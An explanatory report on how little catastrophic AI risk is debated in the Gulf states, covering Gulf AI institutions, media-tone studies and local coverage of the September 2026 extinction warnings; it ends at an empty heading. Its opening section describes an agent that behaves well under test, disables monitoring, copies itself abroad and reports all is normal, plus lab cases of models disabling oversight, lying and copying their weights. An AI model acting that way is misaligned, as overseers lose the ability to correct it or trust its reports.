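# Why Catastrophic AI Risk Is Little Debated in the Gulf States

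## What is catastrophic AI risk, and who takes part in Gulf public debate?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting harm to humanity, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intentions. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the early decades of computing, but it has become a policy issue only in the last few years, as general-purpose AI has grown more capable. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, or "the Gulf states") are spending heavily on AI, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, an international statement on the risks of the most capable models. Yet public debate about those risks appears to be scarce in the Gulf, though how scarce depends a good deal on how one defines the risks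 and public debate.

### Misuse and loss of control

Suppose that a small group wants to start an epidemic but has no trained biologist. An AI model supplies the expertise they lack and corrects their mistakes until they have a pathogen that spreads from person to person. This would be a catastrophe through misuse, because the model does what its users ask and the harm comes from their purpose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, noted that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the practical difficulty of getting materials still hinders novices.

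Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In one hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, manage its cloud servers. Training has left the agent with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. The agent detects when it is being tested and behaves well. Once at work, it switches off its monitoring software, copies itself to rented servers in other countries and reports that all is normal. By the time staff notice and shut down the original, the copies are running where nobody can reach them.

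Bengio and colleagues argue that a scenario like this would require three conditions at the same time. The system must have the necessary abilities, such as planning over long periods, deceiving its overseers and copying itself. It must also tend to use them against people's intentions, and people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do damage.

The propensity can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Developers call a system whose goals conflict with human intentions "misaligned".

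Models have also shown some of these abilities in simple form in laboratory studies. A model that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what it had done. In related work, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. The set-ups were artificial, and models still failed at practical steps such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems they reviewed could not cause a loss of control. However, their evidence stops in December 2025, and they reported that the length of task agents could handle alone had been doubling about every seven months.

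Experts disagree widely about where this leads. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others reply that AI will never gain the required abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The dispute depends on forecasts of what future systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do and where people will use them, which no current experiment can settle. Not every loss of control would be a catastrophe, since the imagined cases range from damaging incidents to human extinction, so a person can reject talk of extinction and still take loss of control seriously.

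Most public discussion of AI's dangers, in the Gulf as elsewhere, is about harms short of catastrophe. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Biased software may reject a qualified job applicant. Automation may put people out of work, and Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to AI. These harms are much better documented than catastrophic ones, but society can still respond to them. A bank can refund a fraud victim, a court can hear the applicant's complaint, and an operator can withdraw a faulty system. Catastrophic harms would be too large or too permanent for such remedies. The boundary is sometimes unclear, since a cyberattack on one company is ordinary crime, but one that cut off a region's power and water for months might not be. The distinction still matters when measuring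 how much catastrophic risk is debated, because an article warning about voice-cloning scams is about AI risk but does not address whether AI might escape human control.

### Six monarchies with 61 million residents

All six Gulf states are hereditary monarchies, but elected bodies have more room in some than in others. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose citizens elect no national officials, according to *Freedom House*, the advocacy group Sanad's summary of a 2026 rating. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruling family. Kuwait's National Assembly was long the most influential legislature among the Gulf monarchies, and Kuwaitis were more active in politics than their neighbours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kuwait*. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended several articles of the constitution for up to four years, though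 State Media Monitor still lists the country as a "constitutional emirate". Bahrain's parliament has two chambers, the Shura Council and the Council of Representatives, and the king received its annual report in November 2026, according to Akhbar Al Khaleej's *الملك يشيد بجهود السلطة التشريعية في دعم مسيرة التطور الحضاري وخطط التنمية* (2026).

These societies are also unusual in how many of their residents are foreigners. *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025) puts the foreign share of the Gulf population at almost 55% in 2022. *GCC* (2026), a table of national statistics from the Gulf migration research programme GLMM, shows a total of 61.4 million residents in 2024. Qatar and the UAE do not publish the split between citizens and foreigners, so De Bel-Air's older estimates are the only figures on it for those two countries.

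| State | Form of government | Residents, 2024 | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Absolute monarchy | 35.3 million | 44% |
| UAE | Federation of seven emirates | 11.3 million | 87% (2022 estimate) |
| Oman | Sultanate | 5.2 million | 43% |
| Kuwait | Emirate, parliament dissolved in 2024 | 4.9 million | 68% |
| Qatar | Emirate | 3.1 million | 88% (2022 estimate) |
| Bahrain | Kingdom with a two-chamber parliament | 1.6 million | 53% |

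In the two states with the highest shares of foreign residents, about one resident in eight is a citizen. A survey of "people in the UAE" is mostly a survey of foreigners unless its designers chose otherwise. Foreign residents also live in the Gulf under conditions that citizens do not face. In Kuwait, for example, the law allows deportation on grounds as broad as the public interest or morals, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

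### The institutions and the money

Gulf governments are the main sponsors of AI in their own countries, and a few bodies recur in discussions of it. Saudi Arabia set up SDAIA, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, in 2019. According to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), the same authority is meant to lead both the development and the regulation of AI. In May 2025 the Public Investment Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to build data centres and models. These include the Arabic language model ALLaM, which Humain took over from SDAIA.

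The UAE's best-known AI company is G42, which also provides cloud services. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan formed it in Abu Dhabi in 2018. He controls the company and is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research body, builds the Falcon language models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi founded in 2019, trains graduate students in AI. Omar bin Sultan Al Olama has been the federal government's minister for AI since 2017 and was the first such minister in the world.

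Qatar came later, with its sovereign wealth fund launching a national AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025. State efforts in Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are smaller, and Kuwait had no national AI strategy before 2024. Alexander attributes part of the gap to how much attention each country's leaders have given AI, since Kuwait's resources are similar to its neighbours'.

Two projects show the scale. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and American partners are building Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster of AI computers that will draw 1 gigawatt when complete. The first 200 megawatts are due to start running in 2026. The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42, the UAE's "national AI champion", as leader of the campus consortium. In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans 3 gigawatts of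 data centres by 2030. Aramco, the national oil company, finished buying 49% of Humain in early November 2026. Aramco is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash this year, and the Public Investment Fund keeps the other 51%. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) covered the deal as business news.

Working data centres in the six Gulf states have a combined capacity of about 1.056 gigawatts, and another 1.19 gigawatts is under construction, according to an industry report obtained by Al Bayan (*الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, 2026). The planned Abu Dhabi campus alone would have nearly five times the capacity of all the data centres now running in the Gulf. War has made its timetable less certain. After Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, Emirati officials began to rethink the single campus,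 and sources told Reuters that most of it would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 says that work is going ahead as planned.

A country can host a data centre without developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, one of the American partners in Stargate UAE, describes the project as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The Gulf might therefore contribute to a catastrophe by supplying computing power for other people's systems, building its own models, or using AI widely in government and industry. All three activities fall under "home programmes", the AI projects that Gulf governments own, fund or direct in their own countries. The term excludes the Gulf's large investments in data centres in the United States.

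### Who speaks, and at what level

Ministers, heads of authorities such as SDAIA and executives of state companies can easily reach an audience. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), an article on the regional start-up site Wamda, reprints the companies' press release in full under a short summary. In the release, Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, calls Humain an "AI powerhouse". News media, many of which belong to the state or to people close to it, carry both official statements and reports from foreign agencies.

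Newspapers also publish opinion. The website of Akhbar Al Khaleej, a Bahraini daily, has sections for daily columns, longer opinion articles and readers' letters, as well as an Islamic supplement. Clerics also reach people through sermons and religious rulings, and academics through lectures, conferences and research papers. Social media are open to almost anyone, including foreign residents. Many of those people have used AI themselves. Estimates based largely on Microsoft's data, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, suggest that over half of the UAE's working-age population uses it, a rate that only Singapore matches. People also discuss AI in several languages. Al Bayan and Akhbar Al Khaleej publish in Arabic, and Arab News and The National in English, so a search in one language will miss what people write in the other.

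A newspaper that prints a warning from California has not necessarily held a debate. It helps to separate three levels at which catastrophic risk can come up in public:

1. Reporting foreign warnings. An outlet tells its readers that a scientist, a company or an official abroad thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. Nobody local takes a position.
2. Local opinion on the danger in general. A columnist, cleric, academic, official or other resident of the Gulf says whether the danger is real, how large it is or what the world should do about it.
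3. Dispute over home programmes. Somebody argues about whether the AI projects of the Gulf states themselves make a catastrophe more likely.

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk also count as participants in the debate. A Saudi columnist who calls fear of extinction a Silicon Valley fantasy takes part at level 2, as does one who shares the fear. At level 3, an official who says that national AI is safe takes part only if the assurance addresses catastrophe, so a promise to protect personal data doesn't count.

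There are real questions to debate at level 3. One is who could shut down a frontier model running in Abu Dhabi if it began to act against its operators' wishes, and whether Emirati or American staff would make that decision. Another is whether TII should let anyone download the weights of its Falcon models, as it has with many of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Others could answer that Falcon is too far behind the frontier to matter, or that open models benefit countries that cannot afford to build their own. That would be a level 3 dispute whichever side was right.

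Domestic programmes do face scrutiny on other grounds. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Zanon (2026) pointed out that the planned campus, a flagship state project, could at full capacity use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The reports on Iranian missiles concern danger to the data centres. Neither the article nor these reports address whether the machines inside could contribute to a catastrophe.

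## How much danger do Gulf media see in AI?

Gulf media mostly present AI as an opportunity and treat its risks as milder than European media do. Two large commercial studies and several smaller academic ones suggest this. But most of this research measures tone, which is a poor guide to how much the media discuss catastrophic risk, since negative coverage might be only about fraud and lost jobs. None of the studies counts how often media across the Gulf mention extinction or loss of control, though a few come close.

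### Milder risks and bigger opportunities

Both large studies come from CARMA, a company headquartered in Dubai that analyses media coverage for brands and other organisations. The first, *Hype, hope or harm?*, assessed 12,000 articles about AI published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets in 37 markets, and polled 6,300 people in 19 markets.

Nearly 60% of European coverage portrayed AI's risks as medium or high in impact, compared with about 40% in the Middle East and Africa, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Saudi media put the risks at low to medium and wrote mainly about automation, decision support and investment. About two thirds of coverage in the Middle East and North Africa described AI as "transformational", meaning that it would change whole economies, compared with half in Europe. Worldwide, 57% of articles about AI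 were optimistic.

The 40% figure also covers countries outside the Gulf, such as Egypt and Jordan, so it is not a Gulf average. Gulf outlets probably have a large influence on it, though. When CARMA repeated the analysis in 2026, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were among the five markets in the region with the most coverage.

For that second study, reported in *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), CARMA assessed 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 in 45 markets and ran a new poll of 6,300 people. The report's charts of opportunity and risk include a bar for each of the three Gulf states, but the bars have no percentages on them. According to the captions, which give only the general picture, the UAE led its region in describing AI as transformational, and the region as a whole treated AI's risks as low to medium in severity. The region wasn't unusual in this, and coverage in China put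 the least emphasis on high-impact risks.

Worldwide, optimistic coverage of AI fell from 57% to 47%, and negative coverage rose by 15 points to 28%, as journalists wrote more about lawsuits, fake images, cybercrime and the use of AI in war. Some of the change may come from the eight markets CARMA added to its sample between the two studies. The figures are global, so Gulf coverage may not have followed the same trend.

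CARMA's results call for some caution. The company sells its services to communications departments and is based in a country whose government promotes AI. The 2026 report lists the numbers of outlets, articles and respondents, but not the rules for deciding whether an article portrays a risk as low, medium or high. Sanchis writes that Gulf markets seem to stress economic competitiveness over social uses of AI, "notably Saudi Arabia and the UAE, depending on your full dataset". The last five words look like a leftover from a chatbot's draft, which leaves some doubt about whether anyone checked the claim. Because the second study stops in June 2026, neither study covers the extinction warnings that many Gulf outlets carried that September.

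Even if the regional gap is real, it may partly reflect the kind of AI news that the Gulf produces. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* found that optimism in the 2025 coverage peaked around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements, and that 69% of articles about AI investment were positive. The Gulf has plenty of such events. In 2025, for example, Saudi Arabia announced $14.9 billion for AI infrastructure at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. Editors who cover local events will print a lot of good news about AI, whatever they think of the risks.

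### Saudi readers are more excited than their newspapers

Saudi Arabia is the only Gulf state where CARMA's results allow a comparison between the media and the public. In the first poll, Saudis' excitement about AI was 20 points above the global average and their fear was 6 points below it. Their excitement was also 14 points higher than Saudi media portrayed, but their trust in AI was 10 points lower.

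Middle East AI News takes the last figure as a sign that people are more enthusiastic about AI than confident in how institutions govern and use it. However, CARMA's 2026 poll asked people which emotion they felt most strongly about AI. If the earlier poll used the same question, Saudis who felt both excited and trusting had to choose one, so the poll may have missed some trust among those who picked excitement. The comparison also sets people's answers beside CARMA's own reading of the emotions in news articles, which is a very different kind of measurement.

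The samples are small, too. The 2026 poll included 300 Saudis, and the first poll had the same total sample and number of markets. Even a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, so the 20-point lead in excitement is probably real, but the gap in fear could be much smaller than it looks. The 2026 poll covered no other Gulf state, so CARMA cannot say whether the UAE's enthusiastic coverage matches what people there feel.

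Still, these results do not suggest that Saudi newspapers are playing down a widespread fear among their readers. Readers may be calm because of what they read, and a single poll cannot rule that out.

### Caution about AI, or bad news in general?

Gulf outlets may print little bad news about AI because they print little bad news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East published between January 2022 and September 2024. Its Middle Eastern sample is in effect a Gulf one, since all 1,239 of the sample's articles on AI come from The National in Abu Dhabi, Gulf News in Dubai and Al Jazeera English in Doha.

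Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write out the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted a moral as cautionary if the keywords included terms such as "risk", "safety", "privacy" or "accountability". Compared with North American outlets, the odds that an article had a cautionary moral were about 36% lower in Gulf outlets, 48% lower in Indian outlets and 54% lower in Chinese outlets. The Gulf outlets were therefore the most cautious of the three groups outside North America.

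The models also classified each article as positive, neutral or negative. North American newspapers were negative in about 33% of their AI articles and 41% of their articles on other subjects, compared with 13 to 15% and 15 to 25% in the other regions. Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for this difference in tone, the gap in caution between the Gulf and North America almost disappeared, while Chinese and Indian outlets remained less cautious. In other words, a negative article about AI in Gulf News was about as likely to carry a warning as a negative one in The New York Times, but Gulf News ran fewer negative articles.

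This would mean that the Gulf's news culture in general needs explaining, rather than a special calm about AI. The evidence for it is weaker than it first appears, because the models rated tone by how an article presented AI. An article that describes AI as dangerous will count as both negative and cautionary for the same reason, so controlling for tone removes part of the difference that needs explaining. Piper and Pearman accept that their method cannot establish causes. The comparison with other subjects is stronger evidence, because outlets in all three regions outside North America were less negative even when AI was not the topic.

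Journalists' choice of sources could also matter. Al-Attar and Al-Faisal's *Framing of AI in Emirati news website* analysed 336 Arabic-language items about AI, published up to the end of 2022 on the websites of two Emirati dailies, Al-Ittihad and Al Bayan. Most were positive and very few were wholly negative. Al Bayan had no wholly negative items, although mixed ones outnumbered positive ones there. On both sites the most common sources were political leaders, ministers and government officials. Al-Attar and Al-Faisal see spreading awareness of AI in line with the state's strategy as the media's role, and do not treat the positive tone as a failing.

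They also conclude that reliance on official sources leads to positive coverage. This is plausible, but their statistics do not support it. They tested whether an average differs from zero, which cannot show that official sourcing and positive coverage are related.

A conference abstract on Arabic-language news, *News, Society, and Democracy* (2025), hints at a similar link. It compares Al Jazeera with the Arabic services of the BBC, CNBC and the German broadcaster DW from April to October 2023. Al Jazeera used positive frames (the angles from which journalists present a story) the most, such as economic progress or AI as a personal assistant. Al Jazeera and CNBC relied most on industry and business sources. The BBC used negative frames the most, and it quoted academics, citizens and governments more than the others did. But the broadcasters also differ in ownership, audience and editorial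 tradition, so their sources may explain only a small part of the difference in framing.

### How often catastrophe comes up

The leading risk in CARMA's worldwide sample in 2025 was the loss of human oversight. Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* reports that journalists focused on this risk more than the public, who worried more about cybercrime and misinformation. It was no longer the leading risk in the first half of 2026, as coverage moved towards cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance.

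By then, AI systems "operating beyond meaningful human oversight" accounted for 13% of what Sanchis calls the drivers of distrust in the media, and the danger that AI could make it easier to create biological, chemical or other dangerous materials for 1%. Members of the public took both more seriously. When CARMA asked them which risks they considered serious, 40% chose the first and 22% the second, though these figures are not directly comparable with the media figures because respondents could choose as many risks as they liked.

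The oversight category is also much broader than loss of control. It would presumably include a bank that lets software refuse loans without review, as well as a system that nobody can switch off. CARMA tracked a narrower theme, "AI as an existential threat", as one of 16 recurring storylines, but it was not among the four that Sanchis names as the most prominent of early 2026. Those were AI as a boost to productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. The chart of these storylines covers the whole world and does not show the Gulf separately. If Gulf outlets seldom discuss extinction, this may be partly because most outlets elsewhere seldom do either.

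The academic studies add little on this point. Al-Attar and Al-Faisal sorted the risks in their Emirati sample into categories such as misuse, breaches of privacy, job losses, bias and technical shortcomings. Neither extinction nor loss of control is among the categories. The largest category on Al-Ittihad's site was "unexpected" risks, but the examples they give are rivalry between states and possible future harm to children, not an AI system escaping control. Another category, the headlong speed of AI development, concerns the need for people and institutions to improve their skills. They add that neither site presented the risks in a way meant to frighten readers. However, their sample ends a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the extinction debate reached a mass audience only in 2023.

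The conference abstract covers a period that began a month before AI executives and scientists signed a public warning of extinction in May 2023, and includes that warning. In the abstract, the dominant negative frames are ethical considerations and the fear that AI will replace people.

*News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting how often Gulf media present AI as dangerous. The researchers took stories about AI in journalism from March 2022 to March 2024 and assigned each a main frame. They used the "Pandora's box" frame for stories about the need to act before a possible catastrophe or uncontrollable consequences. It fitted one of 10 stories from Qatar's Al Jazeera English, two of 19 from CNN and one of 15 from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Al Jazeera's share was about the same as CNN's, but 10 stories are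 far too few to support a conclusion, and articles about newsrooms are unlikely to discuss human extinction.

Saudi newspapers do publish alarming headlines about AI. Alasmari (2024), in *AI Discourse Dynamics in Arabic Media*, collected 163 headlines from 2023 in Alwatan, Okaz, Asharq Al-Awsat and Al-Eqtisadiah. One said that AI would eliminate 80% of jobs. Another said that 500 OpenAI employees were threatening to resign, which Alasmari saw as an appeal to readers' anxiety. Alasmari classified the headlines by whether they appealed to logic (54%), emotion (34%) or authority (12%), so the results do not show how many concerned catastrophe.

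Individual articles can also differ greatly from the averages. In September 2025 the business pages of a Saudi daily carried Arab News' *The age of AI with an agenda has arrived* (2025), which described AI systems as "negotiating, deceiving, even threatening" to pursue goals nobody had explicitly given them. This is close to the standard account of how a loss of control might begin. The article attributed the behaviour to a leaked report from "Anthroworld", apparently an invented name for a foreign AI company. On the same page, the president of Microsoft Arabia called AI "a generational shift" in how people work.

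## How did Gulf outlets report the extinction warnings of 2026?

Gulf newspapers reported the extinction warnings of September 2026 quickly and often under alarming headlines, but most of the text came from abroad. In a sample of 13 articles from ten outlets, seven credit a foreign agency or broadcaster, and at least three more probably drew on one. No headline or summary mentions an expert from the Gulf or a domestic programme. The sample is too small to show how much of the Gulf press covered the story, but readers in at least five of the six states could find it in their own newspapers.

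### Nine days in September

On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry experts' fears that advanced AI could pose an existential threat to humanity.

The next day Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

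Arabi21 Lite's *باحث عمل في "OpenAI" و"Anthropic" يكشف تفاصيل خطيرة بعد استقالته* (2026), from an Arabic site outside the Gulf, reported that Coxon's posts on X had more than 20 million views on Wednesday morning. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen them by Thursday. American journalists began to explain the background. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, discussed "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

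Other researchers joined in, including Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down so that controls could catch up with their models' abilities. *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק: "אנחנו חייבים להאט"* (2026), on the Israeli news site Ynet, listed some of his reasons: models were starting to contribute to their own improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into a major online platform during an experiment. Amodei also acknowledged incidents at Anthropic, including Iranian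 and Houthi actors using Claude to develop weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down. On Monday 14 September a former Google DeepMind employee also warned that AI could kill everyone.

### What ten outlets printed

The Saudi news site Akhbaar24 had covered the story by Wednesday in *باحثون: الذكاء الاصطناعي يخرج عن السيطرة ويهدد حياة البشر* (2026), which translates as "Researchers: AI is getting out of control and threatening human lives". The headline makes the danger sound present, whereas Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and worried about what later ones might do. The site misspelled his name as "Hubringer", but its summary gave both his estimate and Coxon's complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI were rushing towards superintelligence. The page's related stories were about new iPhones, Google's photo bin and an Android update for cars.

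The same day, the business daily Al-Eqtisadiah published *تحذير صادم من داخل "أنثروبيك"* ("Shocking warning from inside Anthropic", 2026), crediting the American broadcaster CNBC. The article reported the fear that AI might escape control alongside the huge sums that Anthropic and OpenAI were raising and the stock market listings that investors expected from them.

Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper, ran at least three articles in its English edition in four days. *Anthropic Boss Calls for Slowing Pace of AI Development* (2026) appeared on the day of Amodei's essay. *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026) followed on Monday and described a long-running debate about whether advanced AI could escape human control and whether AI companies were doing enough to prevent this. *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* (2026) came a day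 later and described public alarm as growing.

In the UAE, Al Bayan had already published a two-paragraph report on Türk's speech, with "existential threat to humanity" in the headline. It later ran a report on Amodei's call in its business pages. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) covered Coxon's resignation with text from Bloomberg. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* had a subheading about rogue agents seizing the internet.

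Emarat Al Youm, a Dubai daily, gave a fuller account of Hubinger's position. Its article *باحث شهير: الذكاء الاصطناعي قد يتسبب بفناء "الجنس البشري" خلال 10 سنوات* (2026) reported both his estimate for the next decade and his view that current models pose a low risk. It noted that he had not explained in detail how AI systems might exterminate people. It also quoted Coxon's prediction that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. For a reaction, it cited Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist and UN adviser on AI, who had told the BBC that the posts shocked her.

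The Qatari daily The Peninsula ran an article on Amodei's call, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026), in its "Life Style" section. Kuwait's Al-Anba published *هل يخرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن سيطرة البشر؟* (2026) ("Will AI escape human control?") in its standing section for BBC News Arabic articles. According to its introduction, politicians were playing down the danger, and the UN Security Council would hold a special session on it. Oman Observer ran *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), an explainer from the French news agency AFP on how the argument had developed.

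The table's last column covers only headlines and summaries, except for Al Bayan's short report on Türk, so an article could quote a Gulf expert further down.

| Date (September 2026) | Outlet | Source of the text | Page section | Gulf expert or home programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Al Bayan (UAE) | AFP | World | Neither |
| 9 | Akhbaar24 (Saudi Arabia) | Own byline | Technology | Neither in summary |
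| 9 | Al-Eqtisadiah (Saudi Arabia) | Credits CNBC | Technology | Neither in summary |
| 10 | The National (UAE) | Bloomberg | Technology | Neither in summary |
| 10 | Emarat Al Youm (UAE) | Own credit, with BBC interviews | Life | Neither in summary |
| 12 | Asharq Al-Awsat (Saudi-owned) | Probably AFP | Technology | Neither in summary |
| 12 | Al Bayan (UAE) | AFP | Business | Neither in summary |
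| 13 | Gulf News (UAE) | AFP | Technology | Neither in summary |
| 13 | The Peninsula (Qatar) | Probably AFP | Life Style | Neither in summary |
| 14 | Asharq Al-Awsat (Saudi-owned) | Unknown | Technology | Neither in summary |
| 15 | Asharq Al-Awsat (Saudi-owned) | Unknown | Technology | Neither in summary |
| 15 | Al-Anba (Kuwait) | BBC News Arabic | BBC section | Neither in summary |
| 15 | Oman Observer (Oman) | AFP | Science and technology | Neither in summary |

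These articles belong to level 1, the reporting of foreign warnings. They give no sign that editors hid or softened the subject, since several headlines explicitly mention extinction or the killing of all humans.

The sample has serious limits. It consists of articles found by searching for the warnings, so it cannot show how many outlets ignored them or how prominently the others displayed them. It includes no news article from Bahrain and nothing from Al Jazeera, the Gulf's best-known international broadcaster, though Bahraini outlets and Al Jazeera may still have covered the warnings. The ten outlets are also not all independent of one another. Akhbaar24, Al-Eqtisadiah and Asharq Al-Awsat belong to the Saudi Research and Media Group, and Al Bayan and Emarat Al Youm belong to Dubai Media.

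### Agency copy and translation

A newspaper that subscribes to AFP receives finished articles, in Arabic as well as English, and can publish them within minutes without having to find anyone to interview. Its editors still choose which articles to run, where to put them and what headlines to give them.

The same article can therefore appear in several countries. The Peninsula's byline names only the newspaper, but its article has the same headline as the AFP report in Gulf News and opens with the same words as Asharq Al-Awsat's article of the day before. All three probably come from AFP. If so, four Gulf outlets, including Al Bayan with its Arabic version, took their news of Amodei's call from one agency. Counting them as four separate signs of interest would overstate how much journalism was involved.

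Outlets that run agency copy also adopt the agency's wording. Gulf News reported that the heads of the AI companies wanted a slowdown. Two days later, an AFP article in Oman Observer described the same event as a call for a "pause", which is a stronger demand.

None of this is unique to the Gulf. Fortune ran an Associated Press article on Coxon, and Arabi21 Lite covered the warnings much as the Gulf outlets did, although its summary of the Hubinger article mentioned that there was no clear plan for aligning AI with people, which the summaries in Akhbaar24 and Al-Eqtisadiah left out. Most of the Gulf articles appeared in technology sections, but this means little, since the articles by Scribner and Chivers on the American sites Axios and Semafor did too.

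The journalists' choice of whom to ask for a reaction stands out more. The BBC interviewed a British scientist about the warnings, and Emarat Al Youm relayed her answer to readers in Dubai. The newspaper could have called a researcher at MBZUAI, the AI university in nearby Abu Dhabi. A single local interview would have moved the coverage to level 2, whether the researcher shared Hubinger's fears or dismissed them.

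The summaries of Amodei's call in Gulf News and Asharq Al-Awsat also left out two points of local importance. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, so if American companies slowed down, Abu Dhabi might have to reconsider how much computing power it needs. The Houthis' reported use of Claude directly concerns Saudi Arabia and the UAE, because the Houthis have fired missiles and drones at both countries. Ynet did include the Iranian and Houthi use of Claude in its summary.

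Besides news reports, Gulf readers saw columns about the danger by Fawzia Rashid and Majid Rafizadeh, and the UAE's minister for AI replied to fears of this kind. Riyadh also hosted a UNESCO forum in the same week as the warnings.

### AI at home in the following weeks

Gulf journalists do write their own articles about the control of AI. On 15 October Arab News, which also belongs to the Saudi Research and Media Group, published Hussain (2026), *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*. It concerns transport, logistics and other critical sectors in Saudi Arabia, and opens with the question of how much decision-making authority machines should have.

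This is close to a question about catastrophic risk. A country that lets software run its ports and roads is deciding how much access to give it, and access is one of the conditions for a loss of control. Hussain also says the issue is more pressing now that AI is moving beyond chatbots.

But the article presents oversight as a management problem. Its highlighted points are that companies must balance fast automated responses against human judgement and decide who is accountable when an algorithm makes a critical choice. Its examples include a port that uses AI to reorganise its resources when ships arrive late, and the need to adapt models to Saudi traffic and driving habits. Human oversight here means that a dispatcher can check or overrule a recommendation, whereas the September warnings were about the risk that a system might resist being overruled.

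The difference is understandable, because scheduling software at a port is not frontier AI, and most readers would be puzzled if an article about late ships raised human extinction. A single article also cannot represent everything Arab News wrote about Saudi AI that autumn. But it does show that a Saudi newspaper can ask in public, five weeks after the warnings, how much authority the country should give to machines, as long as the question is about safety, livelihoods and accountability. The article does not show whether the newspaper could as easily ask if Humain's data centres add to the danger of a catastrophe.

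On 27 October, Gulf News returned to the subject of catastrophic risk with an article by one of its own journalists. In *We asked Claude if Anthropic's AI could be a 'catastrophic risk'*, Varghese put that question to Anthropic's chatbot as the company prepared for a $100 billion initial public offering. According to the article's summary, Claude described potential catastrophic risks and stressed the need for safeguards. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence about the danger, because it depends on the model's training and the wording of the question. The article appeared in the markets section, where the risk matters to readers partly because they may be deciding whether to buy shares. So even when a Gulf newspaper produced its own story about catastrophic risk, it wrote about an American company and used that company's product as the featured source.

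### The warnings of 2023

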